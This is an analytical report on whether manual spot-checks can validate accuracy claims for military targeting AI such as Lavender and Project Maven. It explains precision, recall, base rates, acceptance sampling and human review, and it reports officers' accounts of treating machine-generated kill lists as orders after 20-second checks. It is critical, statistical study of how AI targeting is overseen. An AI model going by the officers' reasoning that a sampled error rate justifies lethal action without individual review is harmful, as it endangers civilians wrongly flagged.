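# Accuracy claims for military AI systems and whether manual spot-checks can validate them

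## What an accuracy figure for a targeting system measures

Early in the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of the people whom Lavender, a machine-learning system, had marked as militants, and found the system 90 percent accurate. Abraham (2024) published the figure in +972 Magazine after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers.

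A 90 percent accuracy figure for Lavender could mean that nine in ten of the people on its list were militants, that the list held nine in ten of Gaza's militants, or that Lavender classified nine in ten of all residents correctly. A system can reach 90 percent in one of these senses and do very badly in another, so a reader who picks the wrong sense may greatly misjudge how many civilians were on the list.

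Software of this kind is used for target nomination, the step at which a person, object or place is proposed as a target, before anyone approves a strike. Much of it is classed as decision-support software, which proposes, ranks or describes targets for a human who formally decides. Armed forces emphasise the human's role. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". An accuracy figure for such a system therefore describes its proposals. What happens to a proposal afterwards depends on the task and on the people who receive it.

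### Detecting objects, scoring people, assembling strikes

Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, began by using computer vision to search drone video for objects. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes computer vision as simply picking out objects from a digital screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, the models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, which they can do quickly. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, repeats one officer's account of agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid staccato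 of "Accept. Accept. Accept." A second person can still look at the same image and say whether it shows a truck.

Lavender assessed whether people belonged to an armed group, which no image shows. According to Abraham, the army fed the system data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned their characteristics and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The mistakes that Abraham's sources recalled follow from this method. Police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives had communication patterns like those of operatives. Some residents shared a name and nickname with an operative, or were using a phone that had once belonged to one.

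Accounts conflict on how people reviewed Lavender's output. The officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and checked only that the target was male. The army replied that its systems are auxiliary tools and that an analyst must independently examine each target. The NZ Herald describes a formal process in which an intelligence analyst vets recommendations from Israeli targeting software and a senior officer places those that pass in a "target bank".

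The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines data to propose strikes. It draws on Maven's computer vision and many other sources; CSIS cites Manson's count of 179 data sources in one command's version in 2024. A user selects a detection on a shared map, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how a US Army corps developed the system, describes how the software highlights images for intelligence analysts, then carries a request through the chain of command to the people who choose targets and on to the firing units. The system has since gained large language models, which Manson says speed up the steps around the decision but do not find the targets through computer vision.

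Accuracy is hard to define for this last kind of system. Whether a yellow box contains a tank has a right answer, but the best choice among four aircraft to attack the tank depends on what the commander wants. The figures that advocates publish for the Maven Smart System are mostly about speed and staffing. Probasco reports that about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS says that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Neither figure measures whether the targets were the right ones. If analysts miss a false detection, it goes into a strike proposal along with the correct ones, and a good ranking does not correct the error.

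An accuracy figure for "Maven" may cover only one part of the system. According to a Nordot report relaying Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, and Maven's AI closer to 60 percent. These figures measure detection and are little evidence of how well the platform that receives the detections performs.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a system has to sort people into militants and everyone else. Each person then falls into one of four groups:

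- True positive (TP): the system flags the person, and the person is a militant.
- False positive (FP): the system flags the person, who is not a militant.
- False negative (FN): the system does not flag the person, who is a militant.
- True negative (TN): the system does not flag the person, who is not a militant.

"Positive" here means only that the system raised a flag. Human observers make the same errors. Kraus retells an episode from a US raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, a false negative on their part.

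The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Accuracy is the share of all cases, flagged and unflagged, that the system classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target category, such as militants. Recall is the share of that category's members that the system flags. The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the category, and it does not depend on the system.

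Esri's *How Compute Accuracy For Object Detection works*, a help page for mapping software, illustrates precision and recall with trees. If a model detects 100 trees in an image and 90 of the detections are correct, its precision is 90 percent. If the image contains 100 trees and the model correctly detects 75 of them, its recall is 75 percent. Neither ratio uses true negatives, which have no natural count in an image. For example, there is no set number of things in a satellite photograph that are not tanks. Strict accuracy includes true negatives, so it is an awkward measure for object detection, although reporters often use the word "accuracy" for detection performance.

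Military buyers can be much more exact. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025) invited companies to offer models that detect and classify objects at sea, and asked for precision, recall and F1 scores above 85 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a high value on one cannot make up for a very low value on the other. The government team also planned its own evaluation, using the percentage of missed detections, the false alarm rate and a confusion matrix, a table of right and wrong classifications. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025) identifies the customer as US Special Operations Command.

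For any system that produces scores, the threshold is the score above which the output counts as a target. Lavender's scale from 1 to 100 has no natural line between militant and civilian, so somebody had to choose one. A senior officer whom Abraham identifies as B. said that the number of people marked, which peaked at 37,000, changed all the time because it depended on where the army set the threshold.

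### One population, several systems

A hypothetical case shows how much the measures can differ. In a population of 100,000 people, 2,000 are militants, so the base rate is 2 percent. A system flags 2,000 people, of whom 1,800 are militants.

| | Militant | Not a militant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

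Precision is 1,800 out of 2,000 flagged people, or 90 percent. Recall is 1,800 out of 2,000 militants, also 90 percent. Accuracy is 99,600 correct answers (1,800 plus 97,800) out of 100,000, or 99.6 percent. A briefing could truthfully give either 90 percent or 99.6 percent for the same system.

The 99.6 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that flags nobody would classify all 98,000 non-militants correctly and score 98 percent. When the base rate is low, accuracy mostly reflects the large share of civilians in the population. The next table adds two more systems that could each truthfully be labeled "90 percent".

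| System | People flagged | Militants among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% | 90% | 99.6% |
| A cautious system | 200 | 180 | 90% | 9% | 98.2% |
| A sweeping system | 11,600 | 1,800 | 15.5% | 90% | 90% |
| A system that flags nobody | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 98% |

Nine in ten of the people the cautious system flags are militants, but it misses more than nine in ten of all militants. The sweeping system is 90 percent accurate in the strict sense, but 9,800 of the 11,600 people on its list are civilians. An army that struck everyone on that list would hit more than five civilians for each militant, not counting bystanders. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a "90 percent" figure unless they know which measure was used.

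The sweeping system's trouble comes from the base rate. It flags 90 percent of militants and wrongly flags 10 percent of non-militants, which sounds tolerable. But 10 percent of 98,000 is a far larger number than 90 percent of 2,000. The general relation, with the false positive rate standing for the share of non-militants that the system flags, is:

Precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

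If 2 percent of the population are militants, precision is 15.5 percent. If half are militants, the same software with the same error rates has a precision of 90 percent, so a precision figure applies only to a particular population.

An accuracy figure also applies only to a particular threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add people to the list, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the people added have lower scores than those already on it. Suppose that in the original example a lower threshold doubles the list to 4,000 people and catches 100 more militants. Recall rises from 90 to 95 percent, but precision drops to 47.5 percent, so more than half the people on the list are not militants. Accuracy falls only from 99.6 to 97.8 percent.

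Reports on Maven's early years show the practical difficulty. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, says that a week into combat trials the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, but it does not specify the measure. Kraus, drawing on Manson, says that Maven's early detections were incorrect more than half the time, which means that precision was below 50 percent. The reports may describe different deployments, or one may be wrong, but both could also be true of a model that finds 80 percent of the vehicles in a video and marks a great many rocks as vehicles too.

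Lavender's 90 percent figure fits precision much better than accuracy in the strict sense. Suppose the system scored two million people and classified 90 percent of them correctly. It would have made 200,000 errors. Since it flagged at most 37,000 people, no more than 37,000 of those errors could be false positives, and at least 163,000 would have to be militants it missed. That is more than four times the number of people on the list at its peak, which is hardly credible. Precision also fits Abraham's account of the check, in which staff drew their sample from targets the system had already selected.

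Later accounts mostly keep the looser wording. Ynetnews, an Israeli outlet, reports a "90% accuracy rate". *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, restates this as a "10% misidentification rate". That phrase is fair if it means that one in ten flagged people did not belong on the list. But it could also be read to mean that Lavender flagged one in ten civilians, which would imply a list of roughly 200,000 names.

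Even when the measure is named, an accuracy figure depends on how the target category is defined. In Abraham's account of the check, the 90 percent refers to people who belonged to Hamas, but elsewhere in the same article the remaining 10 percent are people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll might count as a correct answer under the wider description and as an error under the narrower one, which would change the counts that go into the formula but not the formula itself.

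### What a spot-check estimates

Nobody outside an invented example has the full table of four counts. Staff who want to know how often a system is right have to estimate it, and a spot-check, a manual review of a sample of the system's outputs, is the cheapest way. It runs like this:

1. Staff list the outputs they want to judge, for instance all 2,000 people whom the system has flagged at its current threshold.
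2. They draw a sample at random, say 400 names, so that every name on the list has the same chance of selection. If officers picked the names themselves, they might favour the cases with the thickest files.
3. Reviewers go through the evidence on each of the 400 and decide whether the person belongs to the target category.
4. They count. If they confirm 360 of the 400, the result is 90 percent.
5. They project the result to the rest of the list: about 1,800 of the 2,000 flagged people are probably militants, and about 200 are not.

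The projection in the last step is an estimate, because a different draw of 400 names would give a slightly different count. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample result if chance is the only source of error. The reviewers' verdicts in the third step are a reference standard. They stand in for the ground truth about each person, which may differ from what the files say.

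Every name in the sample comes from the list of flagged people, so the check can find only true positives and false positives, the two counts used to calculate precision. The 200 militants whom the system missed are not on the list, so the check gives no information about recall. It also cannot measure strict accuracy, which depends on the unflagged cases too. The cautious system in the table, which misses 91 percent of militants, would score the same on this spot-check as the one that finds 90 percent.

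To estimate recall, staff could sample the unflagged population, but in the example only 200 of those 98,000 people are militants. A random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one on average, and reviewers would have to go through about 4,900 files to find an average of ten. Alternatively, staff could gather a set of militants identified by other means and count how many the system flags. That works only if the set was not used to train the system and resembles the militants nobody has identified yet. These conditions are hard to meet because the known cases are also the obvious training data.

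A commander who wants to know what share of an armed group the list covers needs the missing recall figure. For civilians at risk of being wrongly flagged, the errors among the flagged matter more, and a precision estimate does address those. But precision measures only whether the names on the list are correct, so civilian deaths in the resulting attacks would not lower a figure of 90 percent. Abraham's sources said that the army sometimes bombed a house when the target was no longer in it, and that in the first weeks it permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked.

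Some hold that a random check and a known error rate are enough to justify using a targeting system, others that the real safeguard is human review of every target, and others that a spot-check cannot validate such a system at all. They disagree about how much a sample of several hundred can show, whether the checked targets resemble the ones the army later strikes, whether reviewers of secret files can recognise errors, and whether outsiders can test the accuracy figure.

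## The case that a random check and a known error rate are enough

Some officers who used Lavender thought its known error rate was reason enough to rely on it. They considered that rate tolerable in a war against thousands of fighters whom nobody had time to investigate one by one.

### The check and the authorisation

Before October 2023, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior operatives whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. Abraham writes that an officer had to confirm each target's seniority in Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. The army called this process "incrimination", and it was manageable while the list held a few dozen names. After the October 7 attack, the army extended the category to every member of the military wing. The senior officer B. said that Israel had not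 routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for finding targets. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff randomly checked several hundred targets, which produced the 90 percent figure. The army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Abraham's sources said the army told them to treat the system's output as an order, and that they did not have to ask why the machine had produced it or look at the raw intelligence. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. Another officer, C., recalled that when a strike fell through, he went straight to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting.

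Abraham's account of the check takes up only a few lines, and it leaves out:

- the exact size of the sample
- the list from which staff drew it
- the range of Lavender scores it covered
- who the reviewers were, and whether they could see the machine's score
- the criteria by which they called a case correct
- any margin of error

Ynetnews attributes the 90 percent figure to "the intelligence unit", which suggests that the organisation tested its own tool. In the peer-reviewed legal article *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, Andersin (2025) repeats the figure but warns that reporting on Lavender remains very limited and hard to verify.

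### The army's denial

The army disputes much more than the figure. In an April 2024 statement, reproduced in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a ...". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

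The Israel Defense Forces has a longer version on its website, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026. The army adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst identifies, and that a commander then decides whether to strike. It also says tools such as Lavender cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target "regardless of how accurate they are". Neither statement mentions the random check or gives an error rate.

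If the army's description is right, the view that a random check is enough has no official backing. Some of the anonymous officers hold it, and perhaps so does whoever gave the authorisation they describe. Under the army's stated rule, an analyst may not skip the examination, however accurate the system is.

In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), Elliott, a war crimes researcher, tries to reconcile the two accounts. Elliott suggests that the army describes what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war. This could explain why they disagree about how much analysts reviewed, but it does not explain why they disagree about the software. A system that scores residents on how likely they are to be militants makes predictions, and the army says it has no such system.

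The officers' anonymity is another reason not to treat their account as settled. Cox, a former US military lawyer commenting under Elliott's article, pointed out that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed. RUSI considers the facts contentious and says nobody can fully judge them unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Still, some of the officers who told Abraham about the check defended it, and they had no obvious reason to invent a 10 percent error rate.

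### The officers' argument

One officer who had used Lavender told Abraham that the army had no zero-error policy and handled mistakes statistically. An officer might be unsure about a particular person, but he knew the machine was right most of the time, so he went ahead.

Suppose a proper investigation took one hour per person, which is probably too little for the incrimination process that Abraham describes. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to get through 37,000 names. People in Gaza were constantly changing phones during the war, so some files would be out of date before the analysts finished. A small team could check a sample of several hundred names in a few days and use it to estimate the error rate for the whole list.

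A random check also produces a measured error rate, which the older method may never have had. Abraham reports no error rate for the analysts' incriminations. If the analysts were wrong about 15 people in every 100, a machine that was wrong about ten would be an improvement, but the army could know this only by testing both. A defender of Lavender can fairly ask why critics object to its measured error rate when nobody has measured the analysts' error rate.

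B. gave a more personal reason. Everyone in his unit, himself included, had lost people on October 7, and he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine did the work coldly, which made it easier. The statistical argument depends on this consistency, because a sample represents the rest of a list only if the same process produced all of it. A model that nobody has altered gives the same file the same score every time, while a grieving or exhausted analyst may judge it differently from one day to the next.

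This consistency applies only to the scoring. RUSI notes that a model is likely to reproduce the biases of the people who created, trained and tested it, and it would do so just as consistently. People also chose the threshold, and B. himself said that officers under pressure for more targets sometimes lowered it. The anger he wanted to keep out of individual judgments could still influence that choice.

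Another officer argued that analysts' time was worth spending on a senior Hamas commander but not on a junior militant. For junior targets, he was willing to accept the machine's margin of error, including the risk of killing civilians by mistake.

As a statistical argument, this is the weakest of the officers' reasons. A review prevents harm when it finds a mistake, so reviews are most useful where a mistake is likely or would be especially deadly. Rank is a poor guide to either. If Lavender marks a civilian as a junior militant, he and his family are in as much danger as if it had marked him as a commander. If one junior name in ten is wrong, a perfect reviewer would save one wrongly marked person for every ten files he opened. Someone who took the error rate seriously might have analysts check the names just above the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common. The officer was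 instead weighing how much each kind of target mattered to the army.

### Acceptance sampling

The officers' reasoning closely resembles acceptance sampling, a method that factories and armies have used for decades, though they don't appeal to industrial practice in the remarks Abraham quotes. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains few enough defects. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits the statisticians Dodge and Romig with popularizing the method and traces its early military use to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, because the only full test is to fire it, but shipping them all untested could have led to disaster on the battlefield. Buyers also sample when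 a full inspection would cost too much or take too long, and the officers' complaint was about time.

Until the Second World War, US government inspectors examined every item that the military bought. According to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a study for the Pentagon, the Army published its first sampling tables in 1942. The military then needed far fewer inspectors, and the quality of the goods it received improved.

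The simplest kind of plan has two numbers: the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the largest number of defects the buyer will allow in the sample. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* sets out the four choices behind them:

- The acceptable quality level is a share of defects that the buyer is content with, say 1 percent.
- The lot tolerance percent defective is a higher share that the buyer regards as unacceptable, say 10 percent.
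- The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a lot at the acceptable level because the sample happened to look bad.
- The consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a lot at the unacceptable level because the sample happened to look good.

For a list of targets, the producer's risk would be the chance of rejecting a list that is good enough, and the consumer's risk would be the chance of approving a list with too many wrong people on it.

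If the lot is much larger than the sample and a share p of its items are defective, the probability of accepting it is:

P(accept) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The formula adds up the probabilities of finding no defects, one defect and so on up to the acceptance number, c. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with a sample of 52 and an acceptance number of 3. If 10 percent of the lot is defective, the probability of finding no defects in the sample is 0.4 percent, one defect 2.4 percent, two 6.8 percent and three 12.7 percent. These add up to 22.3 percent, which is the probability that the plan would accept the lot.

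| Share of the lot that is defective | Probability that the plan accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 73.9% |
| 10% | 22.3% |
| 12% | 11.5% |

A buyer who finds 22.3 percent too high has to design a different plan, starting by choosing the two quality levels and the two risks. These give two equations, one for each quality level, and a computer searches for the n and c that satisfy both. For fixed quality levels, lowering both risks takes a larger sample. The buyer sets the plan before the inspection begins, so the results cannot influence the standard.

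The plan may also include a remedy for lots that fail. In NIST's example, inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and replace the bad ones. Doing this consistently keeps the average share of defects that get through at or below about 3.7 percent, even when the factory's output is much worse.

### How far the Lavender check fits

The reported check has some of these features. For others, the published accounts give no answer.

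| Feature of an acceptance plan | The reported check |
|---|---|
| Inspectors draw the sample at random | Yes, according to Abraham's sources |
| Each item either passes or fails | Yes, a person belonged to Hamas or did not |
| Inspecting every item is impractical | Yes, on the officers' account |
| The result decides whether to accept | Yes, the army authorised wide use |
| The lot is uniform and has fixed limits | Not known |
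| Planners set n and c beforehand | Not known |
| Planners choose both risks beforehand | Not known |
| Inspectors can recognise a defect | Not known |
| Rejected lots get a full inspection | Not known, since this one passed |

The first four entries matter, because a random sample is much better evidence than a handful of success stories, and many organisations have bought software on weaker evidence. But an acceptance plan's guarantees depend on some of the missing entries.

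NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality. The Lavender check produced an estimate of 90 percent, and a decision followed. If the army had set an acceptance number beforehand, by deciding to reject the system below, say, 88 percent, the estimate and the decision together would amount to an acceptance plan. If it saw the 90 percent first and then decided it was good enough, nobody can calculate the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad list, because there was no fixed threshold. Abraham's account is consistent with either possibility.

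Another difficulty is that a buyer who accepts a lot accepts only the items in it. Richter and Lorber define a lot as a homogeneous collection of production runs or shifts on a single line. The army's authorisation reportedly covered whatever Lavender would mark from then on, as if a buyer had inspected one crate of bullets and agreed to take everything the factory would ever make. Industry can handle a continuing supply by sampling it repeatedly. The US Army's 1942 tables, for example, set stricter requirements for suppliers with a poor record, which depends on continued sampling. But Abraham describes a single check of Lavender, and RUSI found no indication that the army corrected its models while they were in use.

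Soldiers also tend to discover defective bullets when they fire them, and their complaints reach the buyer. Discovering that a person was wrongly marked requires someone to investigate the strike afterwards. The army did this routinely in earlier wars, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls, but Abraham's sources said it dropped this step for the junior militants Lavender had marked.

The term "consumer's risk" also fits badly here because the people who bore the risk had no say in its limit. In procurement, the buyer sets the limit, and the buyer's own soldiers suffer if a bad lot gets through. In the officers' account, the army produced, inspected, accepted and used the list. Residents of Gaza bore the risk of a wrong acceptance.

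### Whether a 10 percent error rate is tolerable

Even with a flawless acceptance plan, the buyer has to choose two error rates, one acceptable and one unacceptable. No calculation can determine whether 10 percent is acceptable. Someone who fully believes the 90 percent accuracy figure can still think the army should never have used the system.

If the rate held for the whole list at its peak, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake. Defenders of the rate would point to the other 33,300. The army said, in a statement The Guardian printed, that members of an organised armed group such as Hamas's military wing are lawful targets. One of Abraham's sources, who was appalled by the permitted civilian toll, agreed that the law allows the killing of any Hamas soldier. On this view, some mistakes are unavoidable in any war, and what matters is whether another method would make fewer.

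Cox's reply to Elliott offers some legal support for judging an army by what is practical. He wrote that he had taken part in thousands of legal reviews of target files and had sometimes averted civilian deaths by doing so. Still, he called legal review of every file a best practice that is not always possible in a war as large as the one in Gaza. He also thought it reasonable to see the Israeli case as an army using technology to improve its targeting, which can reduce the danger to civilians. However, Cox was writing about lawyers and procedures, and he did not defend a 10 percent error rate or striking people based on a machine's output.

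The comparison with other methods assumes that analysts would otherwise have judged the same people, perhaps less well. The officers did not address the problem with this assumption, which is that the army turned to Lavender because analysts could not produce a list that long. Suppose analysts had investigated 50 senior suspects and got 20 percent of them wrong. Their error rate would have been worse than Lavender's, but they would have put ten people on the list by mistake instead of 3,700. Without Lavender, probably nobody would have targeted most of the people it wrongly marked. A defender can answer that the longer list also reached far more real militants, so the ratio of right to wrong names is still the fair measure. Whether that answer works depends on how much it was worth to kill junior militants at home.

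Critics with a legal background mostly object to acting on the output alone. Elliott imagines a crude model that looks for men of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He writes that killing someone solely on the output of such a model would be reckless and criminal. The 90 percent figure is a possible reply, since a model that crude would flag a great many civilians and should score much worse in an honest check. Andersin emphasizes that the commander needs to understand the software and take enough time to verify the targets it generates. Human Rights Watch (2024) goes further and finds that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. It warns that using them risks breaking the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians.

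These objections depend on whether the standard applies to the list as a whole or to each person on it. A 10 percent error rate describes the whole list, so a commander's only reason to think a particular man was correctly identified is that he is on it. The officers thought this was enough for a junior target. But the IDF says its rules require an individual assessment for each strike and do not permit strikes on a whole category of people. RUSI would also want other intelligence to corroborate an identification unless the machine's certainty was close to 100 percent, and preferably even then.

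Military procurement offers the best precedent for the officers' reasoning, but it does not support a 10 percent error rate either. Richter and Lorber report that US engineers classified defects as critical, major or minor and applied stricter limits to the serious ones, and that the aircraft industry inspected every item for safety. By the late 1980s even small allowances embarrassed the Pentagon, because a plan that accepted a lot with three defects in the sample gave Congress and the public the impression that it was happy to pay for faulty goods. In 1987 the Pentagon ordered a move to plans that allow no defects in the sample. Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1916* reproduces the resulting standard, under which a lot is acceptable only if the random sample contains no nonconforming units. Document Center's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* lists the standard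 as current.

Under the zero-defect rule, a list with one wrong name in ten would pass a check of 30 names about 4 percent of the time, and would almost never pass a check of several hundred. Defenders of Lavender could reasonably say that this standard suits products that a factory can remake, and that intelligence on an armed group will never meet it. Richter and Lorber themselves note that the rule led some contractors and government inspectors to return to examining everything, at great cost.

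How much a 10 percent error rate matters also depends on what happens after Lavender marks a name. If analysts investigate every suggestion from scratch, as the army says they must, they may spend an hour or two on a wrong name. But by the officers' account, the 20-second review would not catch a man marked by mistake, because it confirmed only the target's sex.

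## The case that human review of every target is the real safeguard

The US and Israeli militaries answer worries about targeting software by pointing to the people who use it. The software proposes a target and a person decides whether to strike it, so a mistaken proposal need not lead to a mistaken strike. If the process works this way, Lavender's 10 percent error rate is a poor measure of how many of the wrong people the army attacked, because that number would depend on how many wrong proposals the reviewers stopped.

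### The official position

On March 11, 2026, about twelve days into the US war with Iran, Admiral Cooper promised in a video about his command's use of AI that humans will always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop reports that he also said in the video that the tools sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to NewKerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later assured a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The Israeli army's stated rule has more steps, involving an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander.

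Written American policy requires less than military leaders promise. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Katrina Manson said that leaders promise a human in the loop, while Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thought implied something closer to supervision. The policy may not apply to software like Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on lethal autonomy, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that recommend targets to people. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where AI can be used in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

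Cooper's promise therefore mostly describes how his command works. He has told the public that a person decides, but not how long that person has or what evidence they see.

### Why review could matter more than accuracy

The best argument for the official position is arithmetical. Suppose half of a system's 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers reject 95 percent of the wrong ones and approve all the right ones. The final list has 500 right targets and 25 wrong ones, so it is about 95 percent accurate. A much better system, with 90 percent of its proposals right, would produce a less accurate list if nobody reviewed them.

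In general, if p is the precision of the proposals, a the share of right proposals that reviewers approve, and r the share of wrong proposals that they reject, then:

Precision after review = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Here is the formula applied to Lavender's list at its peak, if 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right and reviewers approved all of those:

| Wrong names that reviewers reject | Wrong names left | Precision after review |
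|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 3,330 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 94.7% |
| 90% | 370 | 98.9% |
| 99% | 37 | 99.9% |

Defenders of the software can also argue that it improves the review. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that analysts previously spent about 97 percent of their time getting hold of the data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the map outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A reviewer can quickly see whether a suspected rocket launcher is next to a clinic. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal result, in which people leave the technical details to the system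 and spend more time on questions such as whether a strike complies with the law of war.

Cukor's figures also show why a fast review is not necessarily a bad one. If an analyst used to spend 97 of the 100 minutes on each target collecting data, software that did all the collecting could cut the job to three minutes without shortening the analysis. But the analysis would improve only if the army used some of the 97 minutes saved for it. If commanders use that time to get through more targets, each target still gets three minutes of analysis.

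People told Manson that Maven might also improve accountability after a strike because it tags every piece of data, which would let an investigator trace what the operators had seen. She thought this depended on how the military used the records.

This assumes that reviewers can tell wrong names from right ones. If they reject wrong names no more often than right ones, their review does not improve the precision of the software's list.

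### Whether the machine is better than the analyst

Advocates of military AI also argue that critics should compare it with people rather than with perfection. One Maven team member, recalling a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. "The machine can't be worse than a human," he claimed, in a remark Kraus quotes. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, recounts how US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

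The shepherd is a good example of what the software might prevent, but he appears in a single video, chosen because it contained a person. A model that marked every bush as a person would have passed the same test. According to the same review, long after the US began using Maven in Ukraine, the system still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed.

In the best-known direct comparison, which Bloomberg reported in 2024, human analysts scored 84 percent and Maven about 60 percent. The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army unit that began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. Press reports were still quoting these figures in 2026, when they were out of date. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps was already retesting its algorithms every 90 days in 2024, and that Brigadier General John Cogbill,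 its deputy commander, graded the system a "C". CSIS says that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024.

Neither review of Manson's book gives a newer head-to-head score. The figure of ten false detections per square kilometre cannot replace the 60 percent figure, because precision also depends on how many detections were right. Ten false detections and one correctly detected vehicle would mean a precision of 9 percent, while ten false detections and 90 correctly detected vehicles would mean 90 percent. The old comparison counts successful identifications but gives no false alarm rate for either side.

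Even an up-to-date comparison would not show how the analyst and the machine work together. Suppose the figures of 84 and 60 percent mean that, out of 100 objects, the analyst finds 84 and the machine finds 60, and that they tend to miss different ones. An analyst searching the same images separately would find about 34 of the 40 objects the machine misses, so together they would find about 94. But if the analyst only checks the boxes the machine has drawn, together they can find at most 60.

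The official position describes the second arrangement, in which a person judges what the system proposes. That review can remove false targets from the list, but it does nothing about objects the system failed to mark, which are sometimes civilians. If an analyst relies on the software to point out people near a target and it misses a shepherd, the screen will show no box that might make the analyst hesitate.

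### Twenty seconds per name

At the reported 20 seconds per junior suspect, reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, so a team of 20 could finish in just over ten hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 37,000 hours in total.

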